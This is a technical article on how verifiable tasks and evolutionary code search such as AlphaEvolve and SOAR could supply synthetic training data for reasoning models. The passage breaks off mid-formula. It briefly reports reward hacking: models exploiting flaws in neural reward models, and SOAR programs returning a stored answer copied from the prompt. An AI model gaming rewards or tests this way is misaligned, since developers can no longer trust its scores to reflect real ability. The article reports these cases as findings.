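# Synthetic training data from verifiable tasks: evolutionary code search as a source of reasoning signal

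## Reasoning models, verifiable tasks and the idea of learning from search

Synthetic data is training data that a model or program produces, rather than data that people write. Developers of large language models use it heavily to improve reasoning, and most of the synthetic data for this purpose comes from verifiable tasks. A task is verifiable if an automatic procedure, the verifier, can accept, reject or score a proposed solution with little enough compute to run many times. Examples include mathematics questions with known numerical answers and programming exercises with tests.

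Verifiers can also guide evolutionary code search. In *AlphaEvolve*, a white paper from Google DeepMind, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a system for finding better algorithms and mathematical constructions. A language model proposes changes to programs, an automatic scorer rates the results, and the best programs become starting points for further changes. Near the end of the paper, they suggest that later models could learn from what the search achieves. The suggestion draws on how developers already train models to reason, and on the fact that checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it.

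### How a model learns to reason

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. They do this by minimising the sum of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Each term is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows large as p approaches 0.

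DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best public example of what comes after pretraining. DeepSeek started from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The company did not deliberately add synthetic data, but it noticed that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

A pretrained model continues text. To make it answer questions, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same kind of loss to a much smaller set of chosen prompts and answers, so that the model learns to produce similar answers. Somebody has to supply those answers, which limits both their quality and their quantity. DeepSeek-AI suspected that human solutions hold a model back because they often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them.

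Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes its own, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents an open recipe for training after pretraining, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a version in which a verification function replaces the reward model. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

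v(x, y) − β · KL

Here v is the verifier's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how much that movement counts against the score.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying this kind of reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. It used a fixed template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace, and then a final answer. Simple rules rewarded the model for keeping to the format and for answering correctly, which a program checked by comparing the answer with the known result or by running the code against tests. The content of the reasoning was not scored. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6%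 to 77.9%. The traces also grew longer, and the model used more of their text to check earlier steps and try alternatives.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek-AI alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1. The first fine-tuning round used only thousands of tidied examples. The resulting model followed instructions better than R1-Zero but scored lower on AIME, at 59.0%, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%.

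The second round of fine-tuning used rejection sampling, which means drawing many outputs from a model and training only on those the verifier accepts. DeepSeek drew several answers to each question from the partly trained model, discarded those that were wrong or messy to read, and kept about 600,000 reasoning examples. For questions whose answers the rules could not check, the company had another of its models compare the answer with a reference solution.

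Rejection sampling can only keep answers the model produces. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With sixteen tries, that chance is 56% when p is 5% and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. In the second case, nearly all the computation goes into answers that are discarded.

DeepSeek also used its large model to train smaller ones, which then reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, a term that also covers training on the outputs of a model that had help from a search.

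### The group-relative advantage

Rejection sampling discards wrong answers. Reinforcement learning makes use of them too, as outputs to move away from, and it needs a number for how strongly to push each answer up or down. That number is the advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates it with the help of a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a half-finished answer. The second network is usually about as large as the model in training, and its job is a hard one, since a long reasoning trace may later reverse what its opening pages assert. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced and used for R1, drops the second network and compares each answer with other answers to the same question:

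A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

R_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. DeepSeek used groups of sixteen, but for a simpler example, suppose that one answer in a group of four is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each of the others, which add up to 0.75. Dividing this sum by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its formula, gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

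| Correct answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

In the top and bottom rows, the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this with a very small constant that keeps the denominator above zero, so the advantage is zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a version with this constant.

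The training step raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A cap limits how much any one step can gain by changing a probability, and the KL term discourages drift over many steps. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so a pointless detour inside a correct answer is reinforced as much as the decisive step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to questions on which nearly all the answers agree. Some researchers have proposed leaving the division out, but a rare success on a hard question then counts for less, and such a success may be the most useful for the model to learn from.

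The top row of the table, where every answer is wrong, matters most for learning from search. All the advantages are zero, so the verifier's scores provide no training signal. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes a milder form of the problem, in which most sampled answers to hard questions score 0 and the group provides little guidance. Rejection sampling has the same problem. A method that finds correct solutions where plain sampling almost never does could supply the missing examples, provided a verifier can still recognise them.

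### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes more work than checking a proposed pair. Dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) succeeds at the twenty-third, 83, while confirming the answer, 83 times 97, takes a single multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get larger. For a 200-digit number that is the product of two 100-digit primes, a computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly, but trial division would need more than 10^96 steps. Faster factoring methods exist, but on ordinary computers their running time still grows much faster with the length of the number than the time needed for multiplication.

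A checker of this sort does not need the answer in advance, so it can confirm new solutions. One of AlphaEvolve's problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, without overlapping, in eleven-dimensional space. Novikov and colleagues report an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. A computer can quickly confirm it by checking that each sphere touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap. This establishes that 593 spheres fit, but not whether 594 would. For problems like this, the verifier returns a score to improve on but cannot show that a solution is the best possible.

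Some solutions are slow or difficult to check automatically, and others can't be checked automatically at all. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because it found their correctness hard to determine, and it made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because the tests took too long to run. AlphaEvolve can spend on the order of 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate because it needs comparatively few candidates, but its scope excludes problems that require a person to carry out experiments by hand.

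### The proposal and what it depends on

A model can perform better when it uses more computation to answer a question. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME with single answers and 86.7% when DeepSeek drew sixteen answers to each question and took the most common one. Novikov and colleagues see AlphaEvolve as a way of using extra computation that improves a model's results much more than repeated sampling does. They call it "a natural next step" to consider distilling this search-aided performance into the next generation of base models, and they think this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. A developer would run the search once, during training, and the new model would then produce on its own some of the answers that the old one reached only with search.

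The white paper reports no such experiment. Its results cover matrix multiplication, more than fifty mathematical problems and four engineering tasks at Google, and its ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) all concern the search itself. AlphaEvolve did benefit Gemini, the model family behind it, by finding a faster way to divide up a matrix calculation. This cut Gemini's training time by 1% but did not change its training data.

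Later publications have barely advanced the proposal. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, lists synthetic data generation among the fields where the system has driven innovation, but does not describe training a base model on AlphaEvolve's runs. The white paper used Gemini 2.0, while the default model since October 26, 2026 has been Gemini 4 Argon, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, which could but need not include distillation from search.

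The proposal can work only if several conditions hold at once. First, the search must find solutions that the model would rarely reach unaided. The white paper provides good evidence for this. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of the mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. It did worse when the researchers kept giving the model the same starting program instead of letting it build on earlier results.

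Those solutions must then be converted into a form that a model can train on. A search produces many scored programs, most of them intermediate, whereas fine-tuning requires prompts paired with texts to reproduce. The best program alone contains little information about how the search found it. Even DeepSeek, which started with ordinary questions and answers, had to filter and rewrite its traces before it could use them.

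The verifier also matters more in training than in search. When AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of Google's model-serving code, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. People can't check 600,000 training examples that thoroughly. If the verifier passes wrong solutions, the model learns to produce more of them. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit flaws in such reward models during large-scale training. Repeated training on model output can also cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety, and the verifier is one of the main possible safeguards against it.

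DeepSeek trained R1 on roughly 80,000 reasoning questions whose answers could be checked automatically, while AlphaEvolve's published problems number fewer than a hundred. Each AlphaEvolve problem also needs its own evaluation program, and searching for a solution may take thousands of model calls.

Finally, the gains must carry over to problems outside the training set. The proposal is worth little if a model learns to recite the coordinates of 593 spheres but gets no better at finding arrangements that nobody has searched for yet. DeepSeek-R1 gives some reason for caution. It outperformed 96% of human competitors on the programming-contest site Codeforces, but DeepSeek-AI saw no large improvement over its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, on software engineering. In that related field, slow tests had kept reinforcement learning to a small scale.

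## How AlphaEvolve searches for programs and what a run leaves behind

One problem that Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The circles may differ in size but must not overlap, and the sum of their radii should be as large as possible. The previous record was 2.634. A simple layout reaches 2.541, with 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and one circle of radius 0.041 in a gap between them.

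A solution gives two coordinates and a radius for each of the 26 circles, 78 numbers in all. The verifier checks that every circle lies inside the square and that, for each of the 325 pairs, the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the two radii. It then returns the sum of all the radii as the score.

### What the user supplies

The user writes the verifier as a function called `evaluate` and provides an initial program, with comments marking the code the language model may change. The rest of the program stays fixed. The initial program can be as crude as a few functions that return constants, but it has to run. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, which describes the commercial version, likewise excludes incomplete code and tasks described only in plain language.

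The user also decides what kind of program to evolve. The program could list the 78 numbers directly, or it could construct a packing by some rule, such as a grid. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and usually chose a third option, a program that is itself a search method. Each program gets the best construction so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it. A call to a language model takes far more computation than moving a circle, so it is more efficient to have the model write a search method once and let that method try millions of packings.

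Early in such a run, programs that rearrange poor packings score well, while later the best programs are those that make fine adjustments. Several programs may therefore have contributed to the final packing. Each program's score depends partly on the packing it started from, so the program and its score alone may not be enough to reproduce the result.

### One cycle of the search

AlphaEvolve starts each cycle by drawing programs from the program database, which stores scored programs. One is the parent, the program to improve, and several others serve as sources of ideas. The white paper gives no formula for this choice, but *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives one for an open-source system of similar design. When CodeEvolve refines good programs, the chance of drawing a program is inversely proportional to its rank. With three programs in the database, the best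 has a 55% chance, the second 27% and the third 18%. In exploratory cycles, all programs have the same chance.

AlphaEvolve then builds the prompt. For circle packing, the prompt would contain the parent's code and score, the other programs with their scores, and instructions for writing edits. The user can add equations, advice or research papers. To get more varied answers, AlphaEvolve can switch at random between alternative wordings and have the model write some of the instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

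The model replies with a short explanation and one or more edits. Each edit has a SEARCH part that copies lines exactly from the parent and a REPLACE part that contains the new lines. If the parent places the centres on a square grid before adjusting them, for example, the model could copy the line that does this into the SEARCH part and write a line for staggered rows in the REPLACE part. AlphaEvolve then replaces the old line with the new one to produce the child program. If the code is very short, the model can rewrite all of it instead. Novikov and colleagues combined Gemini 2.0 Flash, for a large number of quick proposals, with the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, for occasional better ones.

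AlphaEvolve then evaluates the child program, and can do so in stages. For circle packing, a first stage might run the child for a few seconds to check whether it returns 26 valid circles. Only programs that do well enough go on to longer and harder tests, so faulty ones use little compute. The user can also define several scores, or have a language model grade a quality that is hard to compute, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues found that adding scores often improved results even on the one they cared about. They suspect that programs that excel on different scores contain different ideas, which then reach the model through the prompt.

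Finally, AlphaEvolve stores the child with its scores and output, and later cycles can select it as a parent. Many cycles run at once, without waiting for one another.

### Keeping good programs and different ones

If every cycle started from the best program, the database would soon fill with near copies of it. A search that had settled on square grids could then keep adjusting them and never try anything else. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older techniques, MAP-Elites and islands. The white paper only names them, but Assumpção and colleagues explain how CodeEvolve uses both.

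MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by chosen features and keeps the best program in each cell. Suppose the feature is running time. A fast program that builds a grid and scores 2.54 would be in one cell, and a slow one that optimises the coordinates and scores 2.62 would be in another. A new slow program with a score of 2.63 would replace the slow program but not the fast one, so the fast program's ideas would remain available for later prompts despite its much lower score.

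Islands are separate populations that evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange programs. In CodeEvolve's default arrangement, they form a ring, and each island sends copies of some of its top programs to its neighbour. It never sends its best program, because it would soon dominate the other islands too.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. In *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) presented that earlier system as the first use of language models to make discoveries on open problems in the mathematical sciences. The full account appeared in *Nature* as *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023).

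FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The problem is to find the largest one. As *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) explains, FunSearch evolves only a short function that assigns each point a priority. A fixed program then adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a forbidden triple. In eight dimensions, where there are 6,561 points, FunSearch found a cap set of size 512. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024).

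The function describes a pattern in the set that a bare list of its 512 points would not show. Such patterns can also make the search easier. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes an account of how the researchers restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets in a related problem. Searching this smaller space quickly produced much larger sets, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years in the lower bound on the size of cap sets.

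Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Model samples per problem | millions | thousands |
| Time to evaluate one program | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Content of the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, background and feedback |
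| Number of scores | one | one or several |
| Effect of larger models | no benefit | better results |

The last row depends on the problem. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) reports running FunSearch mostly with a cheap 24-billion-parameter model and seeing no improvement in occasional trials of larger ones. With AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost roughly 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly simple inequality, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it did not find the most elaborate constructions. Runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

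### Results and ablations

AlphaEvolve raised the sum of radii for 26 circles from 2.634 to 2.63586. Assumpção and colleagues list a score of 2.63598 for two later systems, including their own. With an open-weight model, CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's figure after about 900 model calls, for about $6. Georgiev and colleagues think further gains on this problem depend largely on computing effort. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* warns that models trained after FunSearch was published may have seen its record-breaking program. The same could be true of AlphaEvolve's packings, which is another reason for caution about later scores.

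AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known construction on only about 5% of the white paper's mathematical problems, and many of the constructions it matched are probably optimal. The larger collection of 67 problems includes some clear failures. In one, AlphaEvolve had to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose running total stays from −2 to 2, whether you add every term, every second term, every third term and so on. It reached a length of 200 before progress slowed, and 380 after the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

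AlphaEvolve's most prominent result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of real or complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. The work for multiplying n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.807 with Strassen's method and n^2.792 with repeated use of AlphaEvolve's.

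AlphaEvolve found the 48 multiplications by evolving a numerical optimiser that searched for them. The verifier rounded the resulting numbers to whole or half numbers so that the method would be exact. Novikov and colleagues tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known number of multiplications in 38, beat it in 14 and needed more in two.

The AlphaEvolve ablations used matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem. On both tasks, results were worse when the prompt left out background information or when AlphaEvolve always started from the same program. Three other changes, tested only on matrix multiplication, also lowered the score: removing the model-written instructions, using only a small model, and letting AlphaEvolve change just one part of the program. The performance curves average three runs per target.

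CodeEvolve's ablations on circle packing support the same conclusion. Repeated prompting with the initial program did worse than evolution, and for 26 circles a plain evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to reach the same score. However, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gideoni, Risi and Gal in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. Some problems may therefore be solvable with much simpler systems than AlphaEvolve.

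### Why small steps reach further than single attempts

The program that found the 48-multiplication method was the product of 15 successive mutations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model makes each of 15 necessary edits correctly with probability 0.05. The chance of getting all of them right in one unaided attempt is

0.05^15 ≈ 3 × 10^−20

or about 3 in 10^20. A search that keeps each successful edit needs an average of 1 / 0.05 = 20 tries for the first edit, another 20 for the second, and so on, which makes 15 × 20 = 300 tries in total.

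This calculation assumes that every partial step raises the score, because the search uses the score to choose which child to keep. If two of the edits help only when both are present, the model has to make them together, which takes 400 tries on average instead of 40 and raises the total to 660. If five edits work only in combination, they alone take 3.2 million tries. A database that preserves variety can reduce the problem by keeping a program that has some of the edits needed, even though its score is no better than its parent's.

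How the user defines the score therefore strongly affects the search. For circle packing, the sum of the radii rewards even a tiny improvement. A verifier that returned 1 for a new record and 0 for everything else would be just as correct, but it would score every result short of a record the same, so the search could not build on small improvements. Georgiev and colleagues met this problem when they looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. The number of touching pairs was the obvious score, but a score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and more successful searches.

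Stepwise search probably has a smaller advantage than the figure of 3 in 10^20 implies. A reasoning model can test and revise its ideas within a single answer, so multiplying 15 small probabilities may not give its chance of success. The number of steps also varies. Pelleriti and colleagues traced the best program of each run back to the initial one and found a median of six steps on mathematical tasks and four on programming tasks, in runs much shorter than AlphaEvolve's. With six steps and the same 5% chance for each, a single attempt at all six has a 1 in 64 million chance of success, while stepwise search needs about 120 tries.

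### What a run records

The final program is a small part of what a search produces. The full record, or search trace, also contains the failures and the route to each success. Pelleriti and colleagues collected such records in a dataset called EvoTrace, which stores six kinds of information:

- the settings of the run, including the task, the model and the search budget
- the full source code of every program, with its score
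- the results of each evaluation, such as output, error messages and running times
- the links between parent and child programs
- the exact prompts, including the earlier programs they contained
- the software and settings needed to run the evaluation again

EvoTrace covers 121 runs of 100 iterations each and 10,672 different programs. In a typical run, the model was called about 134 times, read 1.7 million tokens and wrote 535,000. Across the dataset, slightly more than half of the written tokens were in reasoning traces. Most of this material did not contribute to the final result, since only a handful of the roughly 100 programs in a run lie on the path to the best one. A developer training a model on these records would have to decide what to do with the rest.

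The runs come from four open-source frameworks. OpenEvolve keeps a MAP-Elites-style archive, GEPA has the model write down lessons from earlier attempts, EvoX changes its own search strategy during a run, and ShinkaEvolve rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones. The 16 tasks are six mathematical problems in Python, including circle packing, and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Pelleriti and colleagues used five language models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google.

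### What changes during a run

To find out what the edits did, Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model assign each one to one or more of nine types:

| Type of edit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | changes only numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | improves a detail within an existing routine |
| Architectural change | replaces a core part with a different approach |
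| Composition | adds a new component to the existing ones |
| Efficiency | produces the same output with less computation |
| Bug fix | corrects a defect |
| Pruning | removes a component |
| Refactor | reorganises the code without changing its behaviour |
| External dependency | adds or removes a software library |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for architectural changes and 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits. External dependencies had the highest ratio, 3.58, but this figure is the least reliable of the three because it is based on only 104 edits, and external dependency was the only type for which the model's labels failed a comparison with a human's. The human and the model agreed on the complete set of labels for 74.5% of 200 edits.

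In a second test, Pelleriti and colleagues measured how much of the progress came from tuning constants. They took programs from the middle of runs, left their structure unchanged and adjusted a few constants with a standard optimisation method, using 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 cases where they compared a tuned program with the final result of its run, the tuned program did at least as well. On these tasks, ordinary tuning could achieve most of what the later part of the search achieved.

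The searches also restored code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of the added lines restored lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had removed, typically about five iterations before. In one run, an edit changed a constant from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and a later edit changed it back. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The share of exact copies must be lower than the reported figure, because an appendix explains that the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The paper's main text describes all of these lines as exact copies.

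Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether the breakthroughs were repeatable. They chose 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the prompt behind each one ten more times. The replays almost never reproduced the original program, but the median replay reached 76% of its score. The researchers conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible from the same prompt. This reading is generous because the prompt already contained the parent program, which often scored nearly as well as its child. If a parent packing scores 2.60 and the breakthrough 2.63, a replay that returns the parent unchanged reaches 99% of the new score without reproducing any of the gain. In one of their examples, the replays reached 96% of the breakthrough's score by reverting to the parent.

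## Turning the record of a search into training examples

Suppose a circle-packing run contains a program that places the centres on a square grid and scores 2.60. The model reasons that the grid wastes space, replaces it with staggered rows, and produces a child that scores 2.62. A different edit to the same parent scores only 2.55. Later, a descendant of the better child reaches 2.63, the best score of the run. A developer could turn this history into several kinds of training example:

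| Example | What the prompt contains | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Final program | the problem | the program that scores 2.63 |
| Improving edit | the problem, the parent and its score | the edit that raised the score to 2.62 |
| Preference pair | the problem, the parent and its score | the 2.62 edit in preference to the 2.55 edit |
| Reasoning and edit | the problem, the parent and its score | the reasoning, then the edit |
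| Relabelled failure | a different task, which a failed program happens to solve | the failed program |

Using the final program as a training example comes closest to what Novikov and colleagues proposed. But a whole run yields only one such example, or a few if the developer also keeps the runners-up, and the example omits the steps that led to the program.

Improving edits are more plentiful, and each requires a step that the model has already managed once. Training on them prepares the model for its role in the search, but it may not make the model better at starting from nothing, and it leaves out edits that lowered the score but made a later gain possible. *The Time Value of Evolution* (2026), a paper on evolving trading strategies, describes degrading strategies step by step and training a model with 8 billion parameters on the reversed steps. This guarantees a supply of examples without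 waiting for improvements, though artificial damage may not resemble the weaknesses of real programs.

A preference pair also makes use of the edit that failed. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β · [log(p₊ / r₊) − log(p₋ / r₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the better and the worse edit, r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities it gave them before this training, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, the ratios p₊/r₊ and p₋/r₋ are both 1 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.3, raising the better edit's probability by half and halving the worse edit's probability reduces the loss to 0.542. The pair contains no information about edits that nobody tried, and the better of two edits can still be a poor one. *The Time Value of Evolution* reports 14,735 training pairs with a common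 parent, for a variant of DPO that also requires a margin between the two edits. Those pairs calibrate how strongly an edit changes a strategy's behaviour, not how much money the strategy makes.

Adding the reasoning shows the model why someone might make the edit, which could help on other problems. It also makes the example longer and adds text that the verifier never checked. Relabelling makes the most use of failed attempts, and the best evidence for it comes from a system called SOAR.

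### SOAR's search and its relabelled failures

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) tested SOAR on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. There are 400 training puzzles and 400 test puzzles. SOAR's language model writes the rule as a Python function, which a computer can check against the examples.

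In the search phase, the model writes 3,000 programs for each puzzle and then makes 3,000 attempts to repair faulty ones. The repair prompt contains the faulty program and the grids it produced. SOAR is more likely to repair programs that get more examples right, with a bonus for those it has used less. It then groups all the programs by their output for the new input and chooses two answers to submit by a vote that gives more weight to programs that fit the examples.

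Most puzzles produce no correct program, so training on successes alone would leave out the hardest ones. This is where hindsight relabelling comes in. One puzzle requires turning the grid through 180 degrees. Suppose a program flips it from left to right instead:

| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 3 8 | 3 7 0 | 5 0 0 |
| Required output | 0 0 5 | 0 7 3 | 8 3 3 |
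| Output of the faulty program | 8 3 3 | 0 7 3 | 0 0 5 |

SOAR replaces the required outputs with those the program produced. This creates a new puzzle, "flip the grid", which the program solves by construction. The model learns to connect a set of grids with code that turns the inputs into the outputs, but it doesn't learn how to solve the original puzzle. Many of the new puzzles may also have rules that no person would think to set.

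Relabelling turns 6,000 programs for each of 400 puzzles into 2.4 million possible examples. To train the model to write programs, Pourcel and colleagues kept at most 50 examples per puzzle: 25 of the most accurate and 25 of the least accurate, for variety. To train it to repair programs, they kept up to 50 successful repairs per puzzle, without relabelling, and balanced them by how accurate the faulty program had been. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original model and used about 5% as much computation as the search.

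After four rounds on the training puzzles, they pooled the data from five models, removed near-duplicates and fine-tuned each original model on a selection. Two more rounds followed on the test puzzles, without access to the answers. In these rounds SOAR chose programs by their fit to the examples and by voting, and trained only the skill of writing programs. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved at each stage:

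| Model | Search with the original model | Trained on its own data | Trained on pooled data | After two rounds on test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 14.25 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 19.87 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 25.25 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.38 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 25.62 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.88 |
| Mistral-Large-2, 123 billion | 26.25 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.50 |

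Without search, the same models solved between 1% and 2.5% of the puzzles in a single attempt. The headline result of 52% comes from a vote over the programs of all five models, which together made 30,000 attempts per puzzle.

Four of the five models improved most when they moved from training on their own data to training on pooled data. Training on a model's own data added between 2 and 9 points on the test puzzles. The pooled set covers more rounds as well as more models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models, but a small model trained on it is partly learning from larger ones. SOAR as a whole learned from its own attempts, with no solutions written by people, but there is weaker evidence that a single model can improve itself this way.

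Training produced larger gains than more searching would have. Pourcel and colleagues gave the original 7-billion-parameter model 12,600 attempts per puzzle, to match the computation used in one round of SOAR, including training, and it still did far worse than the trained model.

### Which of SOAR's examples helped

The ablations used the 14-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on the training puzzles. Before fine-tuning, 3,000 sampled programs solved 29.3% of them. Training only on correct programs raised this to 34.7%, and SOAR's mixture of the best and worst relabelled programs raised it to 36.5%. Relabelling added less than two points, or about seven puzzles. Choosing the relabelled programs at random gave 32.4%, worse than using none, so the developer still has to select useful examples even though relabelling makes them correct.

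Successful repairs were more valuable:

| Fine-tuning | Solved by 3,000 samples | Solved by samples plus 3,000 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29.67% | 34.83% |
| one model for writing, another for repairing | 36.46% | 43.88% |
| one model for both | 39.79% | 44.42% |

A model trained only on repairs scored 39.2% at writing new programs, compared with 36.5% for one trained to write them. Training a model only to write programs made it worse at repairing them. Part of the advantage of training on repairs may be recall, because the ablations test the model on the puzzles it trained on, and the repair examples contain correct programs for some puzzles that sampling alone had not solved.

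SOAR's programs for solved puzzles became less varied with each round. For unsolved puzzles, variety fell after the first round and then levelled off, possibly because of relabelling. Pourcel and colleagues also found programs that measured the grid's size and then returned a stored answer copied from the prompt. They suggest removing these by checking whether a program's code contains its own output.

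The SOAR paper describes its method as a possible "drop-in upgrade" for systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Edits that improve a program would carry over easily as training examples, but relabelling failed programs might not. A faulty grid program is an exact solution to some other puzzle, whereas a packing that scores 2.55 solves only the new task of reaching 2.55. A developer could instead relabel the edits. *The Time Value of Evolution* measures how much each edit changed a strategy's behaviour, labels the change low, medium or high, and uses the labels as instructions, so that every edit is a correct response to its instruction.

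### Examples assembled from several attempts

All of these examples use programs or edits as the search produced them. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that builds new examples from parts of existing attempts at a problem. It treats each attempt as a sequence of steps, such as stages of an argument or queries to a search engine. It can extend an attempt in the usual way, merge two attempts, delete a step, move a step from one attempt into another, or join the beginning of one to the end of another. Where cutting and pasting would produce nonsense, as with computer programs, the model writes the combination.

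Most such combinations are useless, so the method also works backwards from the goal. The model divides the problem into sub-goals, each with its own check, and divides them further as the search goes on. The score of an attempt on a goal is

s = α · v + (1 − α) · m

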